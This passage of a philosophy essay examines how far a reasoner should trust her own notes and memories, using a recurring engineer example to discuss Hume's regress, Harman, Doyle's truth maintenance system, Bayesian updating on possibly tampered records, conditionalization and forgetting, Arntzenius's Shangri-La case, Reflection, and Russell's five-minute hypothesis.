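That assumes the check is equally good at catching every kind of mistake, which is unlikely when the engineer checks her own work. Some of her mistakes are slips, such as dropping a minus sign, and she will probably notice those on a second reading. Others come from misunderstandings. If she thinks her gauge shows total pressure when it shows only the pressure above atmospheric, she will misread it the same way every time. Suppose half of her mistakes are misunderstandings, which she never catches, and the other half are slips, of which she catches nine in ten.

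| Length of chain | No check | Check that catches 90% of all mistakes | Check that catches 90% of slips and no misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 90% | 58% |

However often she repeated her own check of the 100 steps, she could not get above 61%, because her misunderstandings would remain. Her growing confidence after each clean check would be partly misplaced. To find the remaining errors, she needs a check that her misunderstandings don't affect, such as a different method, a colleague with different training, or a pressure test on the pipe. The full calculation is more useful here than the bare figure because a colleague can go through its two pages line by line.

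### Hume's argument from fallibility

If the engineer should be less sure of her conclusion because she makes mistakes, perhaps she should also doubt her estimate of how often she makes them. David Hume argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that each new estimate is open to the same doubt, without end. He begins with examples much like hers. A mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he runs over it, and more confident still when his friends approve. Merchants lay out their accounts so that errors show, rather than relying only on a clerk's accuracy. Hume concludes that even in mathematics, people's confidence is a matter of probability, because it depends partly on their record of getting things right.

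Hume then argues that we have to judge how reliable our first judgment was, and that this second judgment may also be wrong. Even if the second judgment supports the first, it is only probable, so he thinks it must weaken our original confidence a little. A third judgment about the second weakens it again, and so on without end. Since no finite quantity can survive endless reductions, he concludes that by the rules of reasoning nothing should remain of our belief.

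The mathematical premise is false, because endless doubts need not destroy a belief. If the first doubt takes away 1% of the engineer's confidence, the next 0.1% of what is left, the next 0.01%, and so on for ever, she keeps about 98.9% of the confidence she started with. Her confidence would sink towards zero if every doubt took away 1% of what was left.

A more basic mistake is to assume that doubt about an estimate always lowers it. Let *C* be the claim that her conclusion is right and *J* the claim that her estimate of her own reliability is sound. Then

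P(*C*) = P(*C* | *J*) × P(*J*) + P(*C* | not *J*) × P(not *J*).

Suppose her conclusion has a 90% chance of being right if *J* is true, and *J* has a 90% chance of being true. Hume's reduction multiplies these to get 81%, but this leaves out the chance that her conclusion is right even if *J* is false and her estimate is unsound. If her conclusion would then have an 85% chance of being right, the total is 89.5%. If it would have a 95% chance, because she had been underrating herself, the total is 90.5%, which is higher than her original 90%. So being unsure of her own reliability is not by itself a reason to lower her estimate.

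Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all belief. He says nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After a few rounds of reflection, he says, the thinking becomes so strained that it no longer affects what we believe. He takes this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. His account explains why people keep believing things, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

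The first step of his argument is still sound. Someone who knows that she makes mistakes should be less sure of a long calculation than of any one line in it. She should allow for this in her overall estimate, but she needn't subtract more every time she remembers that she is fallible. (How confident she should be in a particular note depends on more than her own error rate, and the next section works this out.)

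### Should a reasoner keep its reasons?

Gilbert Harman, who also defended epistemic conservatism, argues in *Change in View* (1986) against keeping the reasons for every conclusion, even though old reasoning can contain mistakes. People can store only so much and can retrieve even less when they need it, so he proposes a principle of clutter avoidance, on which people should not fill their minds with trivialities. Once the engineer has her safe pressure, for example, the intermediate figures mostly get in the way. Harman uses the same principle to explain why nobody should bother to infer every obvious consequence of what she believes.

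In 2005 Weatherson learned, presumably from a computer screen, that the White Sox had won. He holds that the result itself became part of his evidence, so he can now reason from it without going back to how the screen looked.

If people are right to discard their reasons, they can't be at fault for no longer having them. Harman therefore distinguishes two principles about giving up beliefs. He rejects negative undermining, the principle that you should stop believing something whenever you can't connect it with an adequate justification. Following it would make people abandon most of what they know. He accepts positive undermining, the principle that you should stop believing something when you actually believe your reasons for it are no good.

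His main example is Karen, who is told that her aptitude test shows a talent for science and music but little for history or philosophy. This doesn't quite fit her grades, which are good in history and bad in music. She concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music, and decides to take more music and no more history. Some days later she learns that the office mixed up the names and sent her someone else's results, and that her own have been lost.

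Harman agrees with the seemingly obvious view that Karen should now give up everything she concluded from the report, but only if she realises where her conclusions came from. If she has forgotten, she doesn't believe that her reasons for them are bad, so on his view she may go on thinking that the history course was easy. A critic will say that this rewards her for forgetting. Harman can answer that the alternative would require her to keep a record of the origin of every belief in case one turns out to be mistaken.

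### Beliefs that survive their evidence

Harman cites experiments to show that people do not keep such a record. In the best-known ones, reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters then gave them scores unrelated to their performance. According to *Belief Perseverance* on the website Changing Minds, these scores were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25. Afterwards the experimenters told some participants that the scores had been fixed in advance and assigned at random.

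The participants understood and accepted the explanation, but those with high scores still rated their ability higher than those with low scores did, and expected to do better in future. In the second experiment, observers watched the test and overheard the explanation. Ross and colleagues found that they also kept much of their impression of the participants' ability. A longer "process" debriefing, which also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, generally removed the participants' false impressions of themselves.

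These experiments support Harman only in part. The participants learned that their scores were false in the same session in which they received them, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what their opinion of themselves was based on. They had probably found new support for it. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, review evidence that people spontaneously explain what they have been told, and that the explanation then stays in memory independently of the original information. Someone with a high score might recall how well she always understands her friends, and she still has that thought after learning that the score was false. In earlier experiments, people kept a discredited belief more firmly if they had written an explanation for it, and less firmly if they had written one for the opposite claim.

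More recent studies suggest that these effects can last. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, reports several studies in which participants given false negative feedback still felt worse after a debriefing. Some effects lasted a day or longer. *Debriefed but still troubled?* (2019), by Miketta and Malte Friese, reports the same result from an analysis that pooled her studies. But the studies mainly measured well-being and hostility, so they are less direct evidence about belief, since a person can feel bad about a score that she knows is false.

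The results for beliefs about events are mixed. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 373 students a video of a theft. Leading questions then suggested to some of them that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief had taken a camera, not a wallet. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some students still gave the false details. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named the false details. In *Unringing the bell*, a study that planted false childhood memories, 52% of participants believed in the event before the debriefing and 6.8% immediately after. The rate of false memories fell more slowly, from 13.8% to 11%, and then to 6% three days later. *Debriefing works* reports a similar pattern for invented news stories. A week later, people believed the stories less and no longer trusted most of the false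 memories that remained.

These studies may disagree partly because their debriefings denied different things. The debriefing in *Unringing the bell* denied what participants believed, that the event had happened. Ross and colleagues denied only the evidence, and participants had to work out what else to give up. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since some of Greenspan and Loftus's students kept false details that the experimenters had retracted. But Karen's position is closer to that of Ross's participants, because the office tells her that the report was wrong and doesn't mention her history course.

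Siebert and Siebert compared three remedies in an experiment with 251 people, measuring their opinions before the false information and after the remedy. Teaching people about the bias had a medium effect, as did having them write an explanation for the opposite claim. Counter-speech had a very large effect, but it takes more work from whoever issues the correction. All three remedies assume that someone knows which belief needs correcting.

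### When the evidence fails after it is forgotten

Sometimes nobody knows this. Sally learned about broccoli from the *New York Times* but forgot the article. Suppose the newspaper now announces that one of its science reporters invented many of his stories, but doesn't list them. Sally reads the announcement without knowing that his article convinced her about broccoli.

On Harman's view she may keep her belief, because she doesn't think her reasons for it are bad. Philosophers who hold that her present apparent memory justifies the belief can say much the same, since the announcement gives her little reason to distrust that memory in particular. The case is harder for preservationists. If her belief still rests on the justification the article gave her, then the announcement discrediting the article seems to count against the belief. Yet she can't see the connection, and it is odd for a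 belief to be defeated by a reason for doubt that she has no way of applying to it.

She can become slightly less sure of everything she might have read there. This is fair to the evidence but wasteful, since most of those beliefs are fine. The engineer who learns that her thermometer was faulty one spring has the same problem if her notes are undated. If each line gives the date and the instrument, she can find the doubtful ones in a few minutes. A few words about where a note came from may therefore be worth far more than the space they take up, and Harman's worry about clutter applies much less to them than to full reasons.

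### A program that keeps its reasons

Computer programs can keep fuller records than people can. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications and uses those justifications to update its beliefs when something changes. A separate program does the reasoning and reports each inference to the first.

Doyle's program labels every belief "in" if it currently has a valid justification and "out" if it doesn't. A typical justification has two lists of beliefs, and is valid when every belief on the first list is in and every belief on the second is out. The second list lets the program accept something provisionally when there is no reason against it. A premise's justification is always valid because both its lists are empty.

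The table shows the engineer's notes in this form. First, a colleague tells her the thermometer read too low that spring. Then she finds a slip showing she recalibrated it the day before the test.

| Belief | In when | At first | After the colleague's report | After she finds the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valve B jammed with the thermometer at 60 °C | Premise | in | in | in |
| 2. A colleague reports that the thermometer read low | Premise, once reported | out | in | in |
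| 3. A slip shows recalibration the day before | Premise, once found | out | out | in |
| 4. The thermometer was faulty during the test | 2 is in and 3 is out | out | in | out |
| 5. Valve B sticks above 60 °C | 1 is in and 4 is out | in | out | in |
| 6. Water at 70 °C must go round valve B | 5 is in | in | out | in |

When the colleague's report arrives, the program finds every belief that depends on it, directly or through others, and works out their labels again. Belief 4 comes in, so belief 5 loses its justification and goes out, and so does belief 6. The program keeps both beliefs and their justifications, so when the slip turns up it can restore them without anyone repeating the test. If belief 5 had had a second, independent justification, such as a supplier's data sheet, it would have stayed in.

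Doyle also required that beliefs not support each other in a circle. Karen, for example, concluded that the history course was easy because she believed she had no talent for history. Her belief that it was easy now explains away the good grade that would otherwise suggest she does have talent. A person may keep both beliefs because they fit together well, but Doyle's program would trace each one back to the report and mark both as no longer believed.

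When beliefs contradict each other, the program traces the contradiction back to the provisional assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. It also records the conflicting combination so that the reasoning program doesn't try it again.

The program has to store a justification for every inference, including those behind beliefs that are out, and one changed premise may force it to relabel thousands of beliefs. Some sets of justifications have no consistent labelling at all, as when a belief's only justification requires that very belief to be out. Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that the general labelling task is NP-complete, so no known method for it is always fast. A person who tried to reason this way would soon accumulate the clutter that Harman warned about.

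The program also can't judge whether a justification is any good. If the engineer enters a bad inference, the program will keep the result until someone challenges a premise. It can't trace a belief to a source that nobody entered, so it would not help Sally unless she had recorded the article when she read it. Its two labels can't express partial doubt, such as a suspicion that the thermometer was a degree or two off. "Out" means only that a belief has no current support. When belief 6 goes out, the program withdraws the reason for avoiding valve B, but it doesn't supply a reason to think that valve B can take water at 70 °C. The program also can't change pipes the engineer has already rebuilt, or correct her line about the valve if a colleague has copied it into another notebook.

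## How confident should a reasoner be in what a record says?

With Doyle's two labels, the engineer can either believe that valve B sticks or not, but she often needs degrees of belief. If a jam would delay her by ten minutes, she may run hot water through a valve she has some doubts about, but if it could burst a pipe, a small doubt is enough to stop her. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain thinks rain is as likely as not.

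### The line as evidence

Suppose the engineer has forgotten everything about valve B and then finds her old line. Let *p* be the claim that the valve sticks, and *N* the fact that the notebook contains a line to that effect. She wants P(*p* | *N*), the probability of *p* given *N*. Bayes's rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives it:

P(*p* | *N*) = P(*N* | *p*) × P(*p*) / [P(*N* | *p*) × P(*p*) + P(*N* | not *p*) × P(not *p*)].

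P(*p*) is her prior, the credence she had before opening the notebook. About half the valves of this make stick, so she sets it at 0.5. Suppose also that she always wrote down whether a valve sticks, and that she was right 90% of the time about valves that stick and about valves that don't. Then P(*N* | *p*) is 0.9 and P(*N* | not *p*) is 0.1, and her credence should be

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90.

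With a prior of 0.5, her credence equals her reliability. If only one valve in ten sticks, the same line should leave her credence at 0.50. Out of 1,000 valves, 100 would stick. She would correctly report 90 of those and wrongly report 90 of the 900 that work, so half of her lines reporting a sticking valve would be false.

The calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability of *p* divided by the probability of not *p*. Reading the line multiplies her odds by P(*N* | *p*) / P(*N* | not *p*), which is 9 here. Even odds become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become even.

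### When someone may have changed the notebook

Now suppose a prankster has replaced 5% of the notes with ones saying that the valve sticks, whether or not it does. A note saying so could then be the engineer's or the prankster's. If the valve sticks, the chance of finding such a note is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905. If the valve works, the chance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145. Finding the note now multiplies her odds that the valve sticks by only about 6.2.

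| Share of notes replaced | Line multiplies the odds by | Credence with a prior of 0.5 | Credence with a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

With a prior of 0.5 and 30% of the notes replaced, the chance that the prankster wrote this line is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. This is higher than 30% because he always writes that the valve is sticking, while she writes that in only half of her notes. Her credence of 0.72 is the average of the 0.9 she would have if she knew the line was hers and the 0.5 she would have if she knew it was his, weighted by the 54% and 46% chances of each.

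Her credence in a line depends on how the prankster chooses what to write. If he filled in his 30% of the lines by tossing a coin, her credence would be 0.78, and if he knew the truth and always wrote the opposite, it would be 0.63. If he always reported a sticking valve, she could still be 90% sure of any line reporting that a valve works, because he would have written none of those.

She also needs to know what her 90% measures. So far it has been the chance that she records a valve's state correctly, whether or not the valve sticks. Suppose instead that she once checked a hundred of her lines reporting sticking valves and found 90 of them true. That count already reflects how common sticking valves are, so her credence should be 0.9 whatever her prior. The same is true if the line reads "90% sure that B sticks" and she trusts her younger self to have taken their rarity into account. If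 she now applied a prior of 0.1 as well, she would count the rarity twice and end up at 0.50.

### Two notes from one judgment

Suppose the engineer finds a card in her desk with the same note, that valve B sticks. If she treats the card and the notebook as two independent tests, she multiplies even odds by 9 twice and gets 81 to 1, a credence of 0.99. But if she copied the card from the notebook, it would match the notebook whether or not the valve sticks, so once she has read the notebook, the card should leave her credence at 0.90. If she counted the card as a second test, she would put her chance of error at about one in eighty when it is one in ten.

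Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, makes the same point about testimony. If Alice tells you something and then Bob tells you the same thing, Bob's report is typically weaker evidence once you learn that he got it from Alice. Hedden adds that a common source weakens the evidence in the same way whether the reports come from one person or two.

Often she won't know whether the card is a copy. If she thinks it equally likely that she copied it and that she tested the valve again, the card multiplies her odds by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, and her credence becomes 0.94. A card she knows is a copy can still help against the prankster. If she made it before he got at the notebook, and he never had access to her desk, it shows that her original line reported a sticking valve, even if he has since replaced that line. Her credence rises from 0.72 back to 0.90. It can't rise further, because the copy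 repeats any mistake she made in the test.

The records of separate tests can also all be wrong at once if they are kept in the same notebook. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the prankster rewrote the whole notebook to report that valve B sticks every time, and she finds ten entries, each from a different test, all reporting that it sticks. Her credence that it sticks should be only 0.64, lower than if she had found a single entry. Someone who is right nine times in ten has only about a one-in-three chance of being right ten times in a row, so the agreement makes it more likely that the prankster wrote all ten entries.

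### Rereading the same line

She can make this mistake with a single note. Suppose she opens the notebook every morning and treats the line as new evidence each time. If she starts at even odds, her odds after *n* readings are 9ⁿ to 1. By the third morning they are 729 to 1, and her credence is above 0.998. Even a poor record would eventually make her nearly certain. If she was right only 60% of the time, each reading would multiply her odds by 1.5, and twelve readings would push her credence above 0.99.

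Most people would notice that they were rereading a line, but they are less likely to notice if they also write it down again. On Monday the engineer reads the line and writes on a new page that valve B sticks. A month later she finds two pages that agree, becomes more confident, and adds a third. She writes each new page only because of the earlier ones, so she would write it even if the valve worked perfectly. If she treats each page as new evidence, her confidence will keep rising toward certainty, but the chance that she is right stays at 90%. Ten out of a hundred lines like this one are false, and she would become practically certain of all hundred. AI agents that read and rewrite their own notes risk the same feedback loop, which researchers have begun to measure.

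A reasoner should count each judgment once, however often she comes across it in her notes. To do that, she needs to know which lines share an origin, so it helps a great deal to write "copied from page 12" beside a copy.

### Conditionalization, and why forgetting breaks it

In moving from 0.5 to 0.9, the engineer followed the standard rule for updating on evidence, conditionalization. If P₀ is a person's credences before she learns some evidence *E*, and P₁ her credences afterwards, then for every claim *H*

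P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*).

When a reasoner learns *E*, her credence in *H* should become what it previously was on the supposition that *E* is true. She rules out every possibility in which *E* is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

Smith (2013), in a review of Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties*, derives an awkward consequence of the rule. Someone who always conditionalizes can never become less sure of anything she was once certain of. Suppose she is certain of a claim *A*, so that P₀(*A*) = 1. Then "*A* and *E*" is as probable as *E*. Since P₀(*A* | *E*) is the probability of "*A* and *E*" divided by the probability of *E*, it equals 1 whatever *E* is.

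Conditionalization can't be right for people who forget. In William Talbott's 1991 example, he is certain that he is having spaghetti for dinner, because he is eating it. He knows that a year later he will have no idea what he ate that evening. If he eats spaghetti about one evening in ten, his credence by then should be roughly 0.1. But nothing he learns during the year bears on that dinner, so by conditionalization he should stay certain. Smith gives a similar example in which someone rolls a six, sees it, and has forgotten the result a year later. That person's credence in having rolled a six goes from 1/6 to 1 and back to 1/6. Smith allows that forgetting may be some kind of failing, but doesn't think it is a failure of rationality.

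A defender of conditionalization can say that it applies only to learning, and that how to handle forgetting is a separate question. Hedden replies that we would then still need a rule for forgetting.

### Two roads to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius described a stranger case in 2003, in which someone should lose her certainty even though she has forgotten nothing. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will get there. If it lands heads, she goes by the Mountains and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by the Sea, and the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains as she enters Shangri-La. She knows all this before she sets out.

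The coin lands heads. On the road, with mountains all around her, she is certain that she is taking the Mountains route. She then enters Shangri-La with her memory intact. Arntzenius and many others think that her credence in having come by the Mountains should now drop to one half, because she would seem to remember mountains whichever way she had come. In the terms used for the notebook, her memory multiplies her odds by 1, so her odds are just those of the coin.

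Conditionalization doesn't allow this drop in confidence, because she learns nothing on entering that bears on her route. She already knew what the guardians would do. Hedden adds that the same problem would arise if she had been only nearly certain on the road.

The traveller's case is an extreme version of the engineer's case with the prankster. Both have an accurate record that they can't tell from a false one. If the guardians replaced the memories of only one sea traveller in twenty, her credence should be 1 / 1.05, or about 0.95. As that share rises to 100%, her credence falls to 0.5. The chance that someone tampered with a record can lower the credence it supports, even when nobody did.

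### Deferring to a later self

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection in 1984, which links a person's credences now to those she expects to have later. If P₀ is her credence now and P₁ her credence at a later time, then

P₀(*H* | P₁(*H*) = *n*) = *n*.

A reasoner should have credence *n* in a hypothesis *H* today, on the supposition that she will have credence *n* in it tomorrow. Hedden describes a case where this seems right. An envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and someone you trust tells you that you will feel optimistic about your health once you open it, so you should feel optimistic now.

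Reflection goes wrong when the later self will be in a worse position to judge. In Hedden's example, someone expects to get drunk tonight and then believe he can drive home safely, but he shouldn't believe that now. Talbott knows that next year his credence that he ate spaghetti today will be about 0.1, but it would be absurd for him to have that credence with the plate in front of him. The traveller on the mountain road expects her credence that she took that road to be one half once she arrives. Under Reflection, she would have to doubt which road she was on even while looking at the mountains. Defenders usually make an exception for cases where you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence.

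Van Fraassen supported the unrestricted principle with an argument about betting. Suppose that at dinner Talbott is certain he is eating spaghetti and pays $99 for a ticket worth $100 if he is. A year later he thinks the ticket is worth about $10 and gladly sells it for $11. He has lost $88, and anyone who knew how his memory works could have planned the loss. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, or a diachronic Dutch book if the bets come at different times. David Lewis used the same kind of argument to support conditionalization.

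The argument seems to prove too much, since it would make ordinary forgetting irrational. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes two replies. Some philosophers conclude that because Reflection is implausible, something must be wrong with all diachronic Dutch books. Others look for a principled difference that would save the Dutch book argument for conditionalization. Briggs takes the second approach and distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence in a person's credences from those that don't, whether or not the bets are simultaneous.

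Hedden rejects every version of the argument in which the trades happen at different times. Two people can each act sensibly and still bring about a result that is worse for both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each prisoner does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hedden thinks the man who buys the ticket at dinner and sells it a year later is like two such people, because each trade is sensible given what he knows at the time. Calling the pair of trades irrational assumes that a person's earlier and later selves must coordinate in a way that two people need not, which is the point in dispute. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that people obviously should coordinate with themselves, but Talbott's case makes that assumption look much less obvious.

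### Deferring to an earlier self

For someone reading an old note, the more useful principle runs in the other direction. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, follows an idea of Titelbaum's and reverses van Fraassen's formula:

P₁(*H* | P₀(*H*) = *n*) = *n*.

Spohn's own version is slightly stronger, because it supposes all of the earlier self's credences, not just one. If Talbott has forgotten what he had for dinner and learns that he was certain at the time that it was spaghetti, he should be certain of it again. The engineer who reads "90% sure that B sticks", and has no doubt that she wrote it and meant it, should be 90% sure that B sticks.

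The two principles can't both apply to the same change of mind. If each self had to adopt the other's credence, the two credences would already have to be equal. Spohn proposes that a person defer to whichever self she takes to be better placed. She defers to her later self about what she is going to learn and to her earlier self about what she has forgotten. The rule also covers judgment impaired by drink, fatigue or prejudice. Spohn thinks the backward-looking principle also underlies efforts to prevent forgetting, from archives and museums to the invention of writing.

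In Shangri-La, the backward-looking principle is correct but doesn't settle what the traveller should believe. She knows that she was certain of her route while on the road, but after arriving she can't tell which route that was. If she was certain of the Mountains, she should now be certain of them, and if she was certain of the Sea, she should now give the Mountains a credence of 0. To combine these, she needs the probability that she was certain of the Mountains, which is the same as the probability that she went that way. That probability is one half, because a coin toss decided her route. The principle would be more useful if she found a diary that the guardians had missed.

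Spohn also claims that every change in a person's position is either for the better or for the worse, which is hard to accept in the engineer's case. Since writing the line, she has forgotten her test, which makes her position worse, but she may also have learned that her thermometer read too low, which makes it better. Treating these as two separate changes doesn't help, because Spohn grants that his principle doesn't cover a series of changes, and he offers no solution for them.

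The natural approach is for her to start from her old credence and update on what she has learned since. Suppose she wrote that she was "90% sure" valve B sticks, and the news about the thermometer is three times as likely if the valve works as if it sticks. Her odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and her credence falls to 0.75.

### Titelbaum on lost certainties

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, builds this idea into a general rule that treats gaining and losing certainties symmetrically. He calls it Generalized Conditionalization:

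P_later(*H* | certainties lost) = P_earlier(*H* | certainties gained).

If a person has lost no certainties, the left side is just her later credence, and the rule is ordinary conditionalization. If she has lost some, her later credences conditional on those lost certainties must match her earlier credences conditional on what she has learned since.

The rule handles Smith's die by comparing Smith a year after the roll with himself just before it. He is certain of the same relevant things at both times, so his credence in a six must be the same, 1/6. Comparing him only with himself just after the roll, when he was certain of a six, doesn't help, because the rule then requires only that he be certain of a six on the supposition that he rolled one.

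The traveller's case works the same way. We compare what she knows in Shangri-La with what she knew before the toss. She is now certain that she seems to remember mountains, but she knew before the toss that she would seem to remember them whichever route she took. This makes no difference, so she should return to the 0.5 she started with.

Smith objects that memories usually fade gradually. If the man becomes even slightly less than certain of his six, and nothing else relevant has changed, the rule requires his credence to drop immediately from 1 to 1/6. A credence of 0.99 would count as irrational. Titelbaum could answer that the man is still certain that he *seems* to remember a six, which would support a high credence. But that certainty may fade too, and then his credence should drop from 0.99 to 1/6. For his credence to decline smoothly, he would have to lose a long series of small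 certainties one after another, and Smith finds it hard to believe that everyone who forgets does this.

Richard Jeffrey had already devised a rule for people who change their credences without becoming certain of anything. It can describe a gradual loss of confidence, but only for someone who was never quite certain. In 2013, Smith knew of no framework that allowed a person to start out certain and then forget gradually. Titelbaum doesn't claim his rule covers every case, but it works well for comparing two widely separated moments, as when someone reads a diary years later.

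### Hedden and Moss on successive selves

Titelbaum's rule still constrains what a person believes now by what she used to believe, but Hedden's time-slice theory drops that constraint. He starts from a single ideal set of prior credences, P, which reflects how plausible every claim is before any evidence. A person's credence in *H* should be P(*H* | *E*), where *E* is all the evidence she has now. If she only ever gains evidence, she will change her mind exactly as conditionalization requires. If she loses some, she uses what is left. The traveller's present evidence fits both routes equally well, so her credence in each should be one half.

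Hedden argues for this with a science-fiction case. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Under conditionalization, the original's credences constrain a copy's credences only if the copy is the same person, so we would have to settle that dispute to say what either copy should believe about anything. Hedden thinks we only need to know what evidence each copy has.

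Hedden's and Titelbaum's views can give different results when the evidence has no obvious answer. Suppose the engineer once looked over a supplier's accounts and judged it 70% likely to go bankrupt. She then heard that it had gone bankrupt, and later forgot hearing this but still remembered what she had seen in the accounts. By Titelbaum's rule, she should go back to 0.7. On Hedden's view, she should have whatever credence the accounts support, so if that is 0.6, she should have 0.6 even though she used to have 0.7. His view depends on there being one right answer, which many philosophers deny. He replies partly that the right answer can be vague, so the accounts might support a range of credences rather than an exact number.

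Suppose a man's prejudice made him forget all the evidence against one of his beliefs, and he has since lost the prejudice too. Hedden accepts, as a consequence of his view, that the man's belief can now be rational, though he doesn't think it would be knowledge. This is a version of forgotten defeat, so anyone who thought the tabloid reader's belief about broccoli was unjustified will probably object here too. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises a different objection, that on Hedden's rule a person's attitudes can sometimes justify two conflicting bodies of evidence.

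In place of Reflection, Hedden proposes that you should defer to anyone you regard as an expert, meaning someone who has strictly more evidence than you and assesses it rationally. Your past self may qualify, as may a weather forecaster, and it makes no difference that one of them is you. If you have forgotten what you ate for breakfast, you can still defer to your past self about it. On this view, the engineer should treat her own note as she would treat a note by a colleague with the same evidence and skill. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post about Arntzenius's cases, similarly calls a past self's credences "just another source of information".

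Spohn denies that deferring to a past self is just a case of deferring to an expert, and old notes do fit Hedden's definition of an expert badly. His definition requires an expert to have strictly more evidence than the person deferring. The engineer's younger self knew about the test, but she didn't know everything the engineer has learned since. Suppose one entry gives a credence of 0.5 and a later one gives 0.75. Hedden argues that nobody can rationally be certain that two experts have different credences in the same claim. Each expert would know everything the person deferring knows, including the other expert's credence, and by a theorem of Robert Aumann's, rational people with the same priors and such shared knowledge must agree. So at least one of the engineer's past selves was not an expert in Hedden's sense. The engineer can't defer to both, and has to go back to Bayes's rule and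 ask what evidence each entry was likely to rest on.

Sarah Moss, in *Updating as Communication* (2012), also compares a person's successive selves to different people, but gives the earlier self a larger part. On her account, a person first forms provisional credences from the information she recalls from her earlier self, then revises them in light of what she has learned since. Moss developed the account mainly for beliefs about the time and one's own location, which go out of date even if nobody forgets anything. If the engineer wrote yesterday, "The fitter is coming tomorrow," she has to translate this into the belief that he is coming today before she can use it, as she would with a day-old message from a colleague.

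For Moss, the later self can build on opinions that her earlier self passes on, whereas for Hedden she treats whatever she has left of the past as present evidence. The two views give nearly the same results while memory works. In Shangri-La, Moss's comparison seems to support a confidence of one half, because the traveller's memory is something like a message from the road that could just as well be a forgery. But one might also say that the message got through, since nobody tampered with her memory. Whether that is enough depends on whether a message counts as received when its recipient can't tell it from a fake.

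### Could the traveller stay certain?

Some philosophers think it is enough. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, a talk about Arntzenius's story, discusses how to understand Hume's remark that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. If this means only the evidence he has now, the traveller should be one-half confident that she went by the Mountains. If it also includes evidence he had earlier, she has the best possible evidence that she did, because she saw them. Weatherson uses a variant of the story to support his view that remembered facts are themselves evidence.

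Hedden considers a related objection, based on Timothy Williamson's view that knowing something is itself a state of mind. If so, a traveller who went by the Mountains might still know that she did, and her present state would differ from that of a sea traveller who only seems to remember mountains. Hedden answers that she loses this knowledge at the gate, because she could so easily have ended up with the same belief when it was false.

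The two sides also disagree about which credence would be most accurate. Let inaccuracy be the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if she went by the Mountains and 0 if she went by the Sea. If she has to choose one credence in advance for both routes, certainty that she went by the Mountains has an expected inaccuracy of 0.5, while a credence of one half has only 0.25. If she instead chooses only for the case where she goes by the Mountains, and the guardians determine what she will think if she goes by the Sea, certainty is the more accurate choice, with an inaccuracy of 0 compared with 0.25 for one half.

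The dispute is over whether what she should believe may depend on her route when she can no longer tell which route she took. Hedden would say that she can't follow a rule that requires different credences in two situations she can't tell apart. Her defender can say that she isn't following a rule when she enters, because she already believes, for an excellent reason, that she came by the Mountains, and her memory preserves that belief.

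This defence covers only what a person's own memory has kept. When the engineer reads her line after forgetting the matter, her memory has kept neither her belief about the valve nor the evidence from her test. So even someone who thinks the traveller should stay certain can agree that the engineer has to ask how often her notes are right and how likely someone is to have changed them.

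## Can memory be shown to be reliable without relying on memory?

The engineer's figure of 90% must have a source, such as her check of a hundred lines against the valves. Today she either remembers the result of that check or reads it off a sheet, so she is using one record to decide how far to trust another. That is a reasonable way to check a notebook, because her memory may be sound even if the notebook isn't. But if someone asks whether any of her memories and notes are accurate, she has no other record to test them against.

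### The world that began five minutes ago

In 1921 Bertrand Russell pointed out that all our memories and records of the past could be false. The world might have begun five minutes ago, with people in it who seemed to remember a long past that never happened. The engineer would have come into existence with a full notebook in her bag, and the trees outside would already have had their rings. Russell argued that events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so nothing that happens now or later could disprove the hypothesis. He didn't take it seriously, and *Russell on Memory* (Baldwin, 2001) quotes him calling it "logically tenable, but uninteresting". He used it to illustrate that everything that makes up a memory happens in the present, so the memory could exist even if the remembered event had never happened.

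The hypothesis challenges the idea that present evidence can favor a real past, though it gives no reason to think that memories are false or even likely to be. If the engineer would find the same line about valve B whether or not the past was real, reading it leaves her odds of a real past unchanged, as the traveller's memory did in Shangri-La. Her confidence then has to come from how plausible a real past was to begin with.

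In *Skepticism and Memory*, Moon sets out the sceptic's argument that you can't know Russell's hypothesis is false, and that if you can't know this, you know nothing about the past. Moon compares the hypothesis with a story about a demon who plants false memories of events. The demon story threatens less of what people know about the past, because much of that knowledge, such as the name of their home town, doesn't rest on recalling events. Russell's hypothesis threatens those stored beliefs as well.

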